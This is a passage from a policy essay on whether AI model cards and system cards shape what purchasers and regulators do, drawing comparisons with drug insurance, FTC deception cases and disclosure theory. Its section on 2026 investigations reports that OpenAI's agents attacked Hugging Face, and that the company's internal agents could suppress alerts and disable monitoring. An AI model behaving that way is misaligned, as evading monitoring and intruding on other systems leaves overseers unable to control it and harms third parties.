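There is even less evidence on private companies. *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2023) surveyed 1,240 people at organisations in 87 countries. Of these organisations, 78% used AI tools from outside suppliers, and those tools accounted for 55% of reported AI failures. A fifth of the organisations using outside tools did not evaluate the tools' risks at all.

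The others used methods such as reviewing the supplier or adding terms to the contract. Organisations that used seven methods were about twice as likely to find failures as those that used three (51% against 24%). More thorough checking probably finds more problems, but organisations with many checks may also use more AI, which would give them more problems to find.

The survey does not separate model cards from other sources of information. Large customers may not need the public card, since some developers answer their questions privately. Counting how often buyers open public cards would therefore miss some of the research that large customers do. It might also overstate how much smaller customers learned.

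A non-exhaustive search found no published case of any purchaser rejecting an AI model because of its model card or system card. Such cases may well exist in private files.

### What drug insurers need

Drug insurers are an example of organizations that regularly use technical documents. When a new drug arrives, an insurer must decide whether to cover it, for which patients, and how much of the price patients should pay. A mistake can cost the insurer a lot of money.

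Insurers still have trouble getting the information they need. Wang and colleagues explain that an insurer wants to know whether a new drug is worth its extra cost over existing treatments. The FDA doesn't require companies to make that comparison, or to show a benefit of any particular size. The share of drug approvals based only on trials with no comparison group rose from about 4% in the mid-1990s to 17% in 2015–2017. An insurer may therefore learn that a new cancer drug shrank tumours in a third of patients, but not whether a cheaper drug would have done the same.

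Other organisations try to make the comparison. In some countries, public bodies must assess new treatments and advise those who pay for them. In the United States, the non-profit Institute for Clinical and Economic Review does this for selected drugs, but insurers can ignore its advice. Their own committees make the final decision, and these often work with incomplete evidence and don't fully explain their reasoning.

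Purchasers of AI face much the same problem. A hospital choosing between two companies' chatbots needs results for both on the same test, with the same settings. But a developer's card often compares a new model mainly with the developer's earlier ones, as OpenAI did with the HealthBench scores for GPT-5.6. More complete cards would not fix this, because two complete cards can still give results from different tests. A group of purchasers could run the same test on all the models they are considering and share the results. The GovAI Coalition's shared form suggests that purchasers can cooperate like this, though testing would cost much more than writing a form.

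### What regulators do with the documents they receive

The FDA uses documents most directly, since its reviewers can refuse to authorise an AI medical device if the manufacturer's evidence is too weak. But they rely on the confidential submission, not the thin public summary.

A drug label also limits what the manufacturer may advertise after approval. In 2009, Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle a case that partly concerned its promotion of the painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that the FDA had declined to approve. The intended-use section of a model card has no comparable effect. If the operator of an online forum lets the toxicity classifier delete comments by itself, against the card's advice, the card alone gives no official the power to stop the operator.

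California receives incident reports and risk summaries from frontier developers under SB 53. Ziosi says one purpose of these documents is to produce evidence for future policy. That would be worthwhile even if it never led to a fine. But the state still has to work out how to sort the incident reports, and it hasn't yet published its first yearly summary. New York and Illinois have already passed similar laws, which shows that they liked California's approach but isn't evidence that they learned anything from the reports.

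Outsiders can see even less of how regulators use the documents in Europe, where officials see developers' technical documentation in confidence. The search found no public decision by the European Commission's AI Office based on these documents, but its staff could be reading them closely in private.

### The investigations of 2026

The investigations that followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents show most clearly what officials do with published documents. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The attack was not revealed by a system card.

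| Officials | Published material they used | What they demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general, August | News reports about the attack | That OpenAI keep all material related to it |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), October | Not disclosed | Records on incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, privacy policies |
| California, September to November | OpenAI's assurances about safety and its reports on misbehaving agents | Details of every incident known to the company |

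The letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues cites Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware. The officials told the company to preserve everything relating "in any way" to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face*, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama announced a subpoena about OpenAI's oversight and safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). California then subpoenaed the company too (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*).

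The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, had begun a wider investigation that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is 50 pages long. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

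The FTC asked for marketing materials as well as records of incidents, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. It hasn't said whether a system card or any other published document prompted the investigation. Politics may also have been a factor. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably face more government scrutiny than other companies, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this.

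California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most visible use of public documents. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites OpenAI's own report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI's research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

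Voluntary disclosures gave California some of its evidence, but the state still accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has been transparent and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. It also said the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

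A system card can help a company under investigation as well as its critics. OpenAI also cited one in its defence earlier in the year, when the Midas Project accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised. The company replied that the model had completed its full testing process, "as detailed in the publicly released system card" (Fortune).

### When does a public statement become a promise?

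A company's public statements can have legal consequences even without a contract. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

The FTC has applied this rule to privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of misrepresenting how it used its members' personal information, and GeoCities settled. The FTC has since brought many cases against companies that broke promises in their policies. No law had required most of these companies to publish a policy, but once they did, the FTC could hold them to it.

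Officials have started to treat claims about AI in the same way. In December 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software. The agency alleged that the company lacked the evidence to support its claim that the software had no racial or gender bias. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, after claiming to have used millions of faces. Bias and training data are both subjects that would belong in a model card. The settlement bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across groups.

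In another case, Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that used AI to summarise patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing but settled. If it advertises such figures again, it must generally explain what they mean and how it calculated them.

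These cases concerned marketing claims, and settlements don't create binding precedents, but the FTC's test doesn't exempt statements because they appear in a system card. Whether such a statement would affect a customer's choice is harder to determine. An error rate for medical summaries obviously could, but a sentence on page 150 about how a developer isolates its experimental models might not influence someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet.

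In its complaint against OpenAI, the California Department of Justice argues that the company misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. This is still only an allegation, but if the state wins on this point, other developers would have good reason to check every sentence about safety before publishing it.

Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI shows why public statements appeal to officials. The Florida Attorney General alleges OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else on "information and belief", the usual legal phrase for allegations that the state has yet to prove. The state can read a published statement without a subpoena, but it usually needs the company's records to show that the statement was false.

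A formal agreement is a safer way to make a promise binding. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a for-profit company, they obtained 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One obliges the new company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI had long described its mission in public, but the agreements give state officials a specific commitment to enforce. Few regulators get such an opportunity, which arose here because OpenAI badly wanted to restructure and needed both states' permission.

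### Does mandated disclosure usually fail?

Few purchasers seem to act on these documents. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider offer a possible explanation in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that requiring companies to disclose information rarely improves people's decisions, because three groups must each do a difficult job well. Lawmakers have to identify what people need to know, companies have to explain it, and people have to read the explanation, understand it, and apply it to a decision that many of them would prefer not to think about.

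People also have to divide their attention among all the documents they receive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers make this worse, since they tend to respond to a failed disclosure by requiring a longer one.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visits to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. The share of ChatGPT users who open a system card is probably not much higher.

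Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who study public policy, are more hopeful. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they compared disclosure rules on subjects from company finances to drinking water, and concluded that the rules work when the information becomes part of the normal routines of both users and companies. Users must receive the information when they are already making a choice, in a form they can use quickly, and companies must notice that users are choosing differently and improve in response.

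One of their best examples is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County display near the entrance. Customers can read the letter in a second and go elsewhere if the grade is poor. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hygiene scores rose after the county introduced the grades in 1998 and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

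Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found no evidence that the grades reduced illness. They found that the apparent fall was probably illness returning to normal after a salmonella outbreak in southern California that came before the grades. A disclosure can fit well into people's routines and still not achieve its purpose, especially if an inspector's grade is a poor measure of the danger.

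Ben-Shahar and Schneider have the stronger argument about ordinary users of AI, because most people have no natural occasion to consult a system card. Their argument is weaker for institutions, which buy software repeatedly, employ specialists, and can refuse to sign until a supplier answers their questions. Drug insurers come closest to what Fung, Graham and Weil describe, because they must make coverage decisions and employ people to read the evidence.

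The source attributes reached doctors when they were using a tool, long after the hospital had chosen it. ONC could have required suppliers to send the attributes to the hospital's purchasing committee before the hospital signed the contract. The committee could then adopt a rule, such as refusing any tool without results for patients like the hospital's unless the hospital tests it first. OMB's memo requires agencies to obtain a card as part of the purchase, which is the right time, but it would be more useful if it also required them to record how the card affected their decision.

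Enforcement is an exception to both theories because it doesn't require many readers. One campaigner who finds a broken promise in a system card can alert an attorney general, whose case may protect customers who have never heard of the document. This only works well if the law also sets a minimum for what companies must disclose. Otherwise, developers that see California quote OpenAI's own reports in a lawsuit may decide it is safer to keep theirs vague.
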